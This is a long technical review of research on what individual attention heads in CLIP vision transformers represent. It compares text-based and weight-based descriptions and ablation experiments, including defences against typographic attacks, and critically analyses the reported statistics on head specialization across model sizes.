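Here $\text{sim}(\text{TS}, \text{OMP}_1)$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions, $\mu$ is the average similarity between TextSpan's descriptions and the whole pool, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For example, a similarity of 0.62, an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would give a score of 3. Subtracting the average matters because sentences from one pool tend to resemble each other anyway. Because of the absolute value, however, two unusually different sets would also get a high score.

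The scores range from 0.02 to 4.93. They are at least 2 for 14 heads, between 1 and 2 for 21, and below 1 for the other 29. Basile and colleagues print both lists for one head per layer:

| Head | Score | TextSpan, whole head | First component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22.H8 | 4.93 | The letters F, V, D, T and X | The letters F, P, T, X and B |
| L21.H11 | 2.73 | Cyprus, Ontario, Rio de Janeiro, Arizona desert, Scottish highlands | Cyprus, Canadian lakes, Florida Everglades, New England, a cosy indoor scene |
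| L23.H2 | 1.91 | Grouse, penguin, magnolia, dogs, cats | A feline, dogs, a furry animal, Grand Canyon, cats |
| L20.H8 | 0.02 | Galápagos Islands, Norway, "Evocative beauty", "Vibrant urban energy", a skirt | "Unspoiled beauty", Portugal, autumn leaves, "Evocative candid gaze", Cyprus |

Describing only a head's first component can miss part of the head's role. In the animal head L23.H2, the first component mainly concerns cats, dogs and fur, while the grouse and the penguin appear only in the list for the whole head. The head's animal theme therefore seems to span several directions, with birds and pets at least partly separate.

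L20.H8 also shows how much a head's descriptions can vary between runs. It is listed as a place head in the earlier catalogue, but in this run only two of its five descriptions clearly concern places, so it would no longer qualify.

Heads with a clear theme tend to have higher agreement. The 31 heads in the catalogue average 1.85, compared with 0.84 for the other 33. All five heads that score above 3 are in the catalogue: two colour heads (L21.H0 and L23.H8), a place head (L21.H1), an object head (L22.H3) and the letter head L22.H8. But a head can have a clear theme without its first component having the same description as the whole head. Nine of the 31 clear heads score below 1. The lists for L21.H9 and L22.H10 are both mostly hues, yet L21.H9 scores 2.87 and L22.H10 only 0.59.

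Basile and colleagues conclude that in some heads the first component captures nearly all the essential information about the head's role, while in others the role is spread across several components. The second claim is better supported than the first. A high score shows that the first component and the whole head get similar descriptions, but it doesn't show that the other components add little. If every component of L22.H8 separated some letters from others, both descriptions would still be lists of letters. The similar wording of these descriptions may also raise the head's score, because "A photo with the letter P" and "A photo with the letter V" differ in one character and probably have similar text vectors.

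### Whether the components stay the same on other images

Like TextSpan's lists, principal components depend on the images used to compute them. To measure how much, Basile and colleagues computed each head's components on different image collections and compared the results with a spectral similarity, which works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every component from the first collection and every component from the second.
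2. Match the two components with the highest similarity, and multiply that similarity by the weights of both. A component's weight can be its singular value, which measures how strongly the outputs vary along it.
3. Set the matched pair aside and repeat until one collection has no components left.
4. Combine the results into a number between 0 and 1.

If $s_n$ is the weighted similarity of the $n$-th matched pair, and $w_n$ and $w'_n$ are the $n$-th largest weights in the two collections, then

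$$\text{similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}}$$

The measure compares directions, so the two collections can contain different images and differ in size. It also depends on the weight of each direction. Suppose a head uses the same two directions on both collections, with weights of 3 and 1 on the first and 1 and 3 on the second. Both matches are perfect, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each 3, and the similarity is $\sqrt{18/82}$, or about 0.47. A low value can therefore mean that the head writes in the same directions but with different weights.

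Thirteen other image collections were compared with ImageNet. They included scenes (SUN397), textures (DTD), cars, drawings of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-Sketch), traffic signs (GTSRB), satellite images (EuroSAT), handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). One collection was 10,000 images of random noise. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, SUN397 was the most similar to ImageNet on average and random noise the least. The ranking was nearly the same for the other encoders, with a mean correlation of 0.97 between models.

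Similarity fell with depth. Heads in the first layers had almost the same components on every collection, while in the last layers only a few heads per collection stood out. Basile and colleagues looked at three of these more closely:

- **L22.H7**, the season head, kept similar components on several collections with outdoor scenery, most clearly on the satellite images.
- **L22.H11**, the head for colour versus monochrome, had very different components on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains only greyscale drawings.
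- **L23.H10**, the number head, kept similar components on both collections of digits.

Basile and colleagues conclude from these results that the roles of specialized heads are surprisingly stable. That holds for the season and number heads, but they chose those examples because the values stood out, and most late heads were less stable than early ones. L22.H11 also shows that a head's components can change while its role stays the same. When every image is greyscale, the contrast between colour and monochrome doesn't vary, so it can't produce a leading component. A fair test of stability would use only collections in which the head's supposed property varies.

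L23.H10 has similar components on MNIST and ImageNet, which bears on the earlier question of whether this head represents quantity in general or treats groups and numerals separately. MNIST contains only numerals, whereas the head's variation on ImageNet probably comes largely from the number of subjects in the picture. The similarity therefore suggests that groups and numerals use some of the same directions. It doesn't show that they share a scale of quantity, because a written 3 could still lie far from three objects within those directions. A head's weights also make some similarity likely in this test, because they confine its outputs to the same 64 dimensions whatever the images show. L23.H1, for example, kept similar components on the digits but also on random noise, so its result is weak evidence about how it handles digits.

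### Giving each component its own weight

Basile and colleagues also tested whether the directions within a head are equally useful for a task. They learned weights from labelled images in ten collections, with the class texts fixed, and measured classification accuracy. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 averaged 70% unchanged and 84% with one learned weight per head. With one weight for each principal component of each head, it averaged 91%, although this version left out the MLPs and kept only enough components to explain 90% of each head's variance.

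Weighting the directions in each head separately raised accuracy on the house numbers from 70% to 85%. It would have added little if all directions in a head were equally relevant to the task, so some heads seem to mix directions that help to read digits with others that don't. Part of the improvement may come from having about 13,200 adjustable numbers instead of 384. Because the components came from ImageNet in every case, the results are further evidence that these directions remain useful on other images.

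This version has 13,200 weights across 384 heads, so it takes about 34 components on average to explain 90% of a head's variance.

### Taking the directions from the weights

The weight-based method of Gentile and colleagues, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits a head's value-output matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

For each term, the head measures how much of the reading direction $u_i$ a patch's vector contains, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes that amount of the direction $v_i$. The head's whole effect on a patch is the sum of up to 64 of these terms.

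Singular vectors differ from principal components in what they rank. A large $\sigma_i$ means that the head would strongly pass on the direction $u_i$ if a patch contained it. But as Gentile and colleagues acknowledge, patches may rarely contain that direction, and the head may not attend to those that do. A head's first singular vector may therefore contribute little to its outputs on ordinary photographs.

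SITH still relies slightly on images. To correct for the gap between image and text vectors, Gentile and colleagues subtract an average image vector computed on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. They use the same average for all heads, so SITH depends much less on data than TextSpan does.

### Describing a singular vector with COMP

Choosing the concepts closest to a singular vector can give an incomplete description. If a vector stands for a red apple and the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", the nearest entry gives half the meaning. Gentile and colleagues therefore approximate each vector as a sum of several concepts from ConceptNet with non-negative coefficients. Their algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), first takes the concept most similar to the vector. Like other matching pursuit methods, it then uses the residual $r$ to choose each further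 concept. From the second concept on, the score of a candidate $\gamma$ is

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \langle \gamma, \gamma_j \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term measures how well the candidate fits the residual. The second, the coherence term, is its average similarity to the earlier concepts, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The published examples use $\lambda = 0.3$ and five concepts per vector:

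| Writing direction | Concepts, from largest to smallest coefficient |
|---|---|
| L23.H8, first | Pink red, red telephone, red and white factors, scarlet reds, red background |
| L22.H7, first | Late December, winterwear, barren trees in winter, winter buds, winter in valley |
| L21.H11, fourth | Ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego, Catalina Island, southern California |
| L20.H4, first | Two girls, doublepack, two combatants, comedy duos, two credit cards |

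These descriptions are narrower than TextSpan's. TextSpan's list for L22.H7 covers all four seasons, but the head's strongest writing direction concerns only winter. In L20.H4, the same direction fits both two girls and two credit cards, which makes it more plausible that this head represents the number two and not just the presence of people.

Each list covers only one end of its direction. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the choice of positive end is arbitrary. The head can write towards either end depending on the image. Because COMP allows no negative coefficients, the opposite end would need a separate list. For the winter direction, that list might contain summer concepts or something unrelated to seasons.

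### How well the descriptions fit

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with two simpler methods on fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a singular vector and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. For interpretability, GPT-5-mini rated how well the concepts belong together, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly coherent).

| Method | Fidelity | Interpretability |
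|---|---|---|
| The most similar concepts (top-k) | Low, and hardly better with more concepts | High |
| Non-negative matching pursuit without the coherence term | High | Lower, even with five concepts |
| COMP | Close to the vector | High |

The same pattern appeared in all of the last four layers, and both scores improved towards the final layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier heads write lower-level features, which ConceptNet describes less well. They also note that later layers still transform the representation, so CLIP's final projection fits the earlier layers' directions less accurately. Both explanations could also apply to TextSpan's unclear lists in layer 20.

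Even 50 concepts did not fully reconstruct every vector. Still, replacing the singular vectors of layer 23 with their reconstructions barely reduced accuracy on several classification benchmarks. This is a fairly lenient test, because the heads in all other layers were unchanged.

### What the coherence term does to the evidence

The coherence term makes each list more uniform by design. Suppose that COMP has selected "red" and the next candidates are "scarlet" and "velvet". Their inner products with the residual are 0.10 for "scarlet" and 0.25 for "velvet", and their similarities to "red" are 0.70 and 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.3$, "scarlet" scores $0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31$ and "velvet" scores $0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28$. COMP selects "scarlet", although "velvet" fits the unexplained part much better, so the list contains two reds and omits the fabric. The effect tends to grow with each concept added,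 because the residual gets shorter while the coherence term does not shrink.

Five reds in one list are therefore weak evidence that the singular vector represents only red. COMP's high interpretability score is also unsurprising, since GPT-5-mini rated the kind of similarity that the algorithm promotes. The small loss of fidelity from the added coherence is more informative. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the plain method, so comparing the lists from both methods would show which concepts were selected because of the coherence term.

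COMP describes each singular vector separately, so the term can't explain a theme that continues from one vector to the next. In L23.H8, the five strongest writing directions concern red, purple, blue, orange and a combination of yellow and blue. The concept with the largest coefficient for the last of these is "nashville warbler", a yellow bird with a blue-grey head. Agreement across vectors is therefore better evidence of specialization than agreement within one vector's list of concepts.

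Some heads look more specialized by this standard than in their TextSpan lists. L23.H11 is not among the 31 clear heads, but its strongest singular vectors represent individual letters. The concepts for the D vector, for example, include "dbcs", "dasc" and "dohcs". Only three of L23.H0's five TextSpan descriptions fit the label "Material", but the head has writing directions for wax, leather and paper. Another of its directions combines steel with drinks, listing both "stainless iron" and "comforting drink", so the coherence term does not force every list into one theme.

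Gentile and colleagues publish this much detail only for the first five of up to 64 singular vectors in each of six ViT-L/14 heads. The others could be much less uniform. One could describe all 64 vectors of L23.H8 without the coherence term and count how many concern colour, then do the same for a head with a mixed TextSpan list.

### Two meanings of a sharp role

A head can have a specific role because one direction dominates its output and represents a single property. The first component would then explain a large share of the output's variance, but on average it does not in late layers. L22.H8 may be an exception, but its high agreement score is not enough to show this because the score doesn't measure how much variance the component explains.

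A head can also be sharp because many of its directions concern the same property. L23.H8 is the best example so far, since each of its leading singular vectors corresponds to different colours. This kind of sharpness fits better with the low share of the first component.

Whether a head's role lies in one direction or many affects how CLIP's representations can be changed. In L23.H8, deleting the direction for red should leave those for purple and blue in place, so suppressing the head's colour information would mean removing many directions or the whole head. If one direction carried all of that information, deleting it would be enough and would leave the rest of the head intact.

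## Testing a head's role by removing it

Removing a head is a more direct test of whether CLIP relies on it than descriptions or weight directions, which indicate only what the head could contribute. If a head carries location information, removing it should make CLIP worse at identifying where a photograph was taken but barely affect how well it recognizes colours, shapes and animals.

A drop on the location task doesn't by itself show that the removed heads specialize in location, since removing any few heads might cause one. A proper control removes the same number of other heads. The absence of a drop is ambiguous too, because other heads may supply the same information. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an ambiguous result in a network that reads chest X-rays. Removing one head suspected of responding to annotations on the images had no significant effect.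 Removing three suspected heads raised the share of changed predictions from 5% to 10%, but normal images changed at least as often as annotated ones. The paper concludes that the annotation signal is spread over more components, but the result would look the same if the three heads did not carry the signal at all.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mean-ablation, as Gandelsman and colleagues use it, removes only a head's direct effect on the image vector. Later heads can still pass on any location information they received from the ablated head.

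Madasu and colleagues instead set a head's attention weights to zero, which they call soft-pruning. The head then adds nothing, so every later layer receives altered inputs. This captures the head's indirect effects, but it also removes the constant part of its output and gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. Some of the damage may therefore come from this disruption rather than from lost information. The two methods differ least in the final layer, where only that layer's MLP comes after the heads.

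Mean-ablation can understate a head's importance, while zeroing can overstate it, so the sizes of the drops under the two methods are not comparable.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and it often misclassifies birds whose background doesn't match their type. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

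Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, marked every head that seemed to concern named places or kinds of place, and mean-ablated them all. The accuracies for ViT-L/14 changed as follows:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1% → 92.1% | 66.2% → 77.8% |
| Landbirds | 47.7% → 72.9% | 94.8% → 94.9% |

Accuracy rose sharply for both mismatched groups and hardly changed for the matched ones. CLIP therefore lost information about the background but could still tell the birds apart, as expected from the labels.

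Worst-group accuracy also improved in the other two models, but by less. The last column below, calculated from the published group accuracies, shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when a bird appears on the wrong background, averaged over the two types of bird.

| Model | Worst group, original | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | Average loss from wrong background |
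|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 37 → 18 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 37 → 18 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 29 → 15 points |

By this measure, removing the location heads halved the influence of the background in all three models. Other components must account for the remaining half. ViT-H/14 gained little in worst-group accuracy because it also recognizes waterbirds poorly on water, where its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.3% after the removal.

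The random control removed ten heads, and Gandelsman and colleagues report the best of five attempts, which favours the control. They don't say how many location heads they removed. The earlier catalogue has ten place heads in ViT-L/14, so they may have removed a similar number for that model.

Removing random heads still raised worst-group accuracy by ten points in ViT-L/14. This may be because some of them were place heads. If the random heads came from the last four layers, each draw would have included one or two of the ten place heads on average, and the best draw may have included more. Alternatively, the removals could have made CLIP answer "landbird" more often. The worst group in ViT-L/14 is landbirds on water, so this would raise worst-group accuracy without reducing the influence of the background. Group accuracies for the random removals would show which explanation is right,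 but the published figures are only for removing the location heads.

That second possibility makes the exact method of removal important. The main text describes mean-ablation, but the caption of the table with overall accuracies refers to zeroing the direct effects. Compared with mean-ablation, zeroing would shift every image vector by the same amount, which could favour one of the two answers. A general shift toward one answer can't explain the result for the location heads in ViT-L/14, because accuracy rose for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

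### Removing heads by label

Country-211 tests whether CLIP can identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, so it requires the location information that CLIP should ignore in Waterbirds. When Madasu and colleagues removed the location heads with a CCS of 5, the highest score, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect.

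The original accuracy shows that this model is OpenAI's ViT-B/16, whose list of heads with a score of 5 includes only one labelled "Locations", L11.H6. If Madasu and colleagues used that list, removing this one head caused the 8.7-point drop. Removing all ten heads with a score of 5 lowers accuracy by 12.1 points, to 10.72%. L11.H6 is in the final layer, so most of its influence on the output should be direct. Without it, CLIP still performs about 30 times better than chance, so other components also help to identify the country.

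The corresponding test for objects gives weaker evidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, removing object heads from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.02% and removing colour heads to 87.22%. Removing object heads had the largest effect, as their label suggests, but the groups probably differed in size. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has three object heads with a score of 5, two location heads and one colour head. If these were the heads removed, the losses were about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points per head, which hardly distinguishes the three properties.

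The object results also start from an accuracy of 87.6%, far above the original accuracies of 75.68% and 72.07% that the study reports elsewhere for the two ViT-B/32 models on CIFAR-10. The set-up must have differed in some way, so the object results are not directly comparable with the study's other figures.

### High-scoring and low-scoring heads

In a broader experiment, Madasu and colleagues removed either all heads with a score of 5 or all heads with a score of 0 or 1, regardless of label. Removing the high-scoring heads can reduce accuracy much more. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 68.22% to 51.70%, while removing the low-scoring heads cut it only to 65.38%.

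But this model has ten high-scoring heads and only four low-scoring ones. The imbalance is greatest in the LAION version of ViT-L/14, with 21 against three. Dividing each loss by the number of removed heads gives a rough correction:

| Model | Test | Original | Without high-scoring heads | Without low-scoring heads | Loss per head, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% | 1.65 / 0.71 |
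| LAION ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% | 0.30 / 1.24 |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | Oxford-Pets | 65.79% | 48.48% | 49.81% | 1.33 / 2.66 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-100 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | Food-101 | 91.02% | 86.45% | 90.35% | 0.22 / 0.22 |

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the high-scoring heads caused almost six times the total loss of removing the low-scoring ones, but only a little over twice the loss per head. On Food-101, removing either group from LAION's ViT-L/14 caused the same loss.

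The study covers six models and seven image classification tests, or 42 comparisons. Both removals lowered accuracy in 40 of them, and in 30 of those 40, removing the high-scoring heads lowered it more per head. Eight of the ten exceptions come from two models, LAION's ViT-B/16 and the DataComp ViT-B/32. In the other two of the 42 comparisons, both ViT-L/14 models did slightly better on Oxford-Pets after either removal.

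The clearest exception is LAION's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, where removing the six low-scoring heads reduced accuracy more in total than removing the 13 high-scoring ones. Removing the low-scoring heads also did more harm on CIFAR-10 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and in the DataComp model, though the difference was less than half a point. A head can evidently be important even if its list of descriptions is mixed.

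Loss per head is only an approximation, because the effects of removing several heads may not add up. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one may do little damage unless the other is also removed. Madasu and colleagues make a better comparison. They compared removing the high-scoring heads with removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, and averaged the random results over five draws. They report that the random removals consistently did much less damage on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101. A similar comparison on three video retrieval tests gave the same result.

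This control removes the same number of heads, but apparently not from the same layers. Six of the ten high-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the final layer. Ten heads drawn at random from the rest of the last four layers would include fewer than two from the final layer on average, and ten drawn from the whole network would include even fewer. Heads in the final layer may matter more whether or not they specialize. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would separate the effect of specialization from the effect of layer.

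Madasu and colleagues also link high-scoring heads to social bias. They measured how unevenly CLIP represents groups of people when it matches faces with occupations. On the FairFace dataset, removing the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced the measure of racial skew from 64.61 to 55.55. The effect was usually smaller in the other models, and in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the skew rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75. They don't report a random control for skew, which is needed because removing any heads may make a model match faces with occupations more haphazardly, and so less unevenly.

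### When removal helps

Some heads make CLIP worse at a given task. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed the 144 heads of a ViT-B Chinese-CLIP one at a time. This model is a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions, and the task was to find the image that matches a caption. They measured how often the right image was among the top one, five and ten results, then averaged the three rates. Suppressing the most harmful head, L11.H6, raised the average from 79.9% to 81.1%.

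With 144 attempts on the same images, some heads would appear harmful by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore suppressed all the apparently harmful heads together and tested the model on other images. The measure also rose on those images, from 81.1% to 82.6%, so chance can't easily explain the whole effect.

Their method weakens a head without fully removing it. It multiplies the attention weights on the image patches by 0.1, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again, which shifts attention to the class token. If a head gives the patches 80% of its attention, multiplying by 0.1 leaves 0.08, next to 0.20 for the class token, so the patches still receive 29% after rescaling. A head that gave them 95% would still give them 66%. In one test of the factor, performance peaked at 0.1 and declined as the factor fell to 0.02. The change alters the inputs to later layers, so its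 effects include indirect ones.

Which heads are harmful also depends on the images. Lin and colleagues developed an automatic search for the best set of heads to suppress, then tested an English-language ViT-B on a varied retrieval benchmark. With heads suppressed, the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on synthetic ones, such as pictures of code and formulas. Heads that hurt retrieval on natural images may have been useful on synthetic ones, although Lin and colleagues also point out that the synthetic tasks require reasoning that CLIP never learned.

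### Heads that read letters

Written words provide a particularly clean test because an experimenter can add them to any picture. CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears across it, which researchers call a typographic attack. If certain heads process written text, removing those heads should prevent such errors without impairing CLIP's recognition of objects.

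Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used attention weights to look for such heads in *Dyslexify*. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on it. A head that always attends to the bottom of an image would also score well, so the score alone doesn't show that a head responds to text. They then went through the heads from highest score to lowest, adding a head to the set if removing it reduced the errors caused by written words. The search stopped if accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point or more.

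This form of removal sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero but leaves its updates to the patches alone. Later layers therefore receive a changed class token, but the head can still pass information to them through the patches. The set of removed heads included at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. Removing the set improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 22 percentage points. The text in these images was at random locations, so a preference for the bottom of the image can't explain the improvement.

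Hufe and colleagues chose the heads with a search that limited the loss on ordinary images, which partly explains why that loss was small. Other datasets are a fairer check. Accuracy on nearly all of them stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on pictures of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues also varied the attention gradually instead of removing it. The more these heads' attention shifted from the patches to the class token, the less the written word influenced CLIP. This graded response is stronger evidence that the heads play a causal role than a single comparison with and without them.

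In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found letter-reading heads without using class labels. They trained a sparse dictionary, which breaks each head's output into many components that are rarely active at the same time. For each component, they collected the images that activate it most and used CLIP to measure how similar those images are. Images that activate a component for a certain word have little in common apart from the text, so they are less similar than those for a component that responds to mallards, for example. The researchers classified heads as letter-reading if their components had unusually low similarity for their layer.

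A second score measured how strongly patches with text drive a head's components. In late layers, heads with low similarity tended to score high for text, so two different measurements identified the same heads. Liu and colleagues left the many heads between the extremes unassigned.

In the selected heads, they moved all of the class token's attention away from the patches. Averaged over five models, object accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacked images and from 55.1% to 69.9% on another, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. They selected heads with a fixed threshold on the similarity score, whereas *Dyslexify* checked ordinary accuracy during its search, so the small average loss is more informative here. The largest loss was 2.9 points, in ViT-bigG/14. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points.

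Neither study selected its heads with TextSpan. Removing the letter head L22.H8 and repeating the attack would show whether the text descriptions identify a head with the same function.

### Mattering for a task and carrying only one property

These experiments show that some labelled heads matter for the tasks their labels suggest, but they are less informative about whether a head carries anything else. If a head carried both location and colour, removing it would hurt Country-211 but might leave CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, because CLIP can recognize a ship or a frog without knowing its exact colour. The head would then appear to carry only location, because no test required colour.

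Removing a head can also make it look mixed when it is specialized. A head that carries only location can help CLIP recognize objects, since ships, for example, are usually on water. Removing that head would lower accuracy on objects.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of removing three groups of heads: those most important for classifying objects, those most important for locating them in the image, and a matching number of unimportant heads. The first two groups overlapped little, yet removing the classification heads also severely damaged localization. The classification heads may carry information about position as well as identity, or they may carry only identity, which the model needs before it can find the object.

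Waterbirds avoids part of this problem because its backgrounds vary independently of the birds. A fuller test would use one set of images in which colour, shape, number and location all vary independently. One could then remove equally large groups of heads from the same layers, one group for each label, and measure performance on every property after each removal. If the heads are specialized, each removal should mainly reduce performance on the matching property. The published results cover only a few of these combinations of removed group and measured property, and they come from different models and different kinds of removal.

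Even a complete table could miss information that a head shares with others, because removing the head would not lower the score. To detect such information, one could train a simple classifier to predict colour or number from the output of a single supposed location head. A claim that a head carries only one property needs this test as well as removal, because removal only shows whether CLIP depends on the information in the head.

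## Comparing model sizes and training data

Gandelsman and colleagues published head descriptions for only one model, the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14. Scores for six models make it possible to ask whether that model is typical, and whether heads specialize more in larger networks or with better training data. In 2024, Madasu and colleagues concluded that larger CLIP models are generally more interpretable. They later extended this claim to training data, reporting that models with more capacity and richer data tend to have more consistent heads.

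### The scores of the six models

The association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions that fit their label, and the entanglement score measures how often heads share a label. The second-to-last column gives the heads with a perfect CCS of 5, and the last column gives a 95% interval for their share, calculated here with Wilson's method.

| Model | Training data | Association | Entanglement (lower is better) | Heads with a CCS of 5 | 95% interval |
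|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.167 (8 of 48) | 9–30% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.145 | 0.520 | 0.229 (11 of 48) | 13–37% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.208 (10 of 48) | 12–34% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.166 | 0.541 | 0.271 (13 of 48) | 17–41% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.453 | 0.359 | 0.250 (16 of 64) | 16–37% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.562 | 0.343 | 0.328 (21 of 64) | 23–45% |

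The share of heads with a CCS of 5 fits the claim well. It rises from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 in both families, and for each architecture it is higher in the OpenCLIP model (trained on DataComp or LAION-2B) than in OpenAI's. Only 5 of the 720 possible orderings of the six values would show both trends.

Some of the supporting text doesn't match the figures, however. The 2024 study describes OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but its table shows the opposite. The later study cites the share of heads with a score of 0 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (0.021, or one head out of 48) as a sign of weak alignment. But LAION's ViT-L/14, which the study presents as a contrast, also has one such head, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has four.

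### The ranking changes with the threshold

A perfect score is only one possible threshold. Adding up the published shares gives the number of heads that pass others.

| Model | At least 3 fit, judged by hand | At least 3 fit, GPT-4o | At least 4 fit, GPT-4o | At most 1 fits, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 21 (0.437) | 36 (0.750) | 23 (0.479) | 4 (0.083) |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 7 (0.145) | 30 (0.625) | 21 (0.438) | 8 (0.167) |
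| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 17 (0.354) | 38 (0.792) | 24 (0.500) | 4 (0.083) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 8 (0.166) | 37 (0.771) | 25 (0.521) | 6 (0.125) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 29 (0.453) | 42 (0.656) | 29 (0.453) | 11 (0.172) |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 36 (0.562) | 54 (0.844) | 40 (0.625) | 3 (0.047) |

LAION's ViT-L/14 comes first in every column. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is much weaker evidence for the claim about size. With GPT-4o as the judge and a threshold of three or four, it scores below both of OpenAI's smaller models, and it has the largest share of heads with almost no consistency. It beats the smaller models only on perfect scores.

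For the smaller models, the direction of the training data's effect depends on the measure. The association score is higher with OpenAI's data, by 29 percentage points for ViT-B/32 and 19 for ViT-B/16. But the share of perfect scores is higher with OpenCLIP's data, by about six points, or three heads, for both models.

The two columns for "at least 3" use the same threshold, so the difference between them comes from the labels and the judges. With GPT-4o, LAION's ViT-B/16 gained 29 heads and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 only 13, so the difference is not just uniform leniency, which would have left the order of the models much the same. The uneven gains matter most when comparing the two LAION models, which are the best test of size because they share their training data. The share of consistent heads rises from 17% in the smaller model to 56% in the larger one when labelled and judged by hand, but only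 from 77% to 84% with GPT-4o. The estimated effect of size therefore shrinks from 40 points to 7.

### What 48 or 64 heads can show

The lowest and highest shares of perfect scores, 8 of 48 heads and 21 of 64, differ by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 31 points. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.054, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.08. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the underlying shares were equal.) The evidence for a real difference is borderline, and it is weaker still because these two models are the extremes of six. A test of all six shares together gives a p-value of 0.47, so chance could easily produce this much variation.

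Pooling the models makes the comparisons only slightly clearer. The two ViT-L/14 models have a CCS of 5 in 29% of their heads, compared with 22% for the four smaller models. The difference is 7 points, with an interval from −3 to 17. OpenCLIP's models have a CCS of 5 in 28% of their heads and OpenAI's in 21%, and the interval for that difference is nearly the same.

The best evidence for the claim is the consistent order of the six shares, which these tests do not use. But the order holds only for perfect scores, and Madasu and colleagues described the trends after seeing the results.

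The intervals also treat each head as an independent draw, although the heads of one network train together and may affect one another's roles. If one head already supplies colour, another may be less likely to. The main uncertainty is how much the percentages would change if the same model were trained again from different random starting weights, which can't be estimated from a single copy of each model. Even if heads were independent, reliably detecting a difference like that between the two ViT-L/14 models, 25% against 33%, would take about 520 heads per group, the number of late heads in eight copies of each model.

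### Broad labels and the depth of the network

A head can score 5 with a label as broad as "Objects" or "Descriptive", and such labels are more common among heads with perfect scores in the small models. The next table excludes heads labelled "Objects", "Subjects", "Visual", "Descriptions" or "Descriptive". It also repeats both counts for the last sixth of each network, which is four layers in ViT-L/14 and two in ViT-B.

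| Model | CCS of 5, last four layers | Same, without broad labels | CCS of 5, last sixth | Same, without broad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 17% | 6% | 21% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 23% | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 21% | 15% | 33% | 29% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 27% | 15% | 33% | 21% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 25% | 19% | 25% | 19% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 33% | 23% | 33% | 23% |

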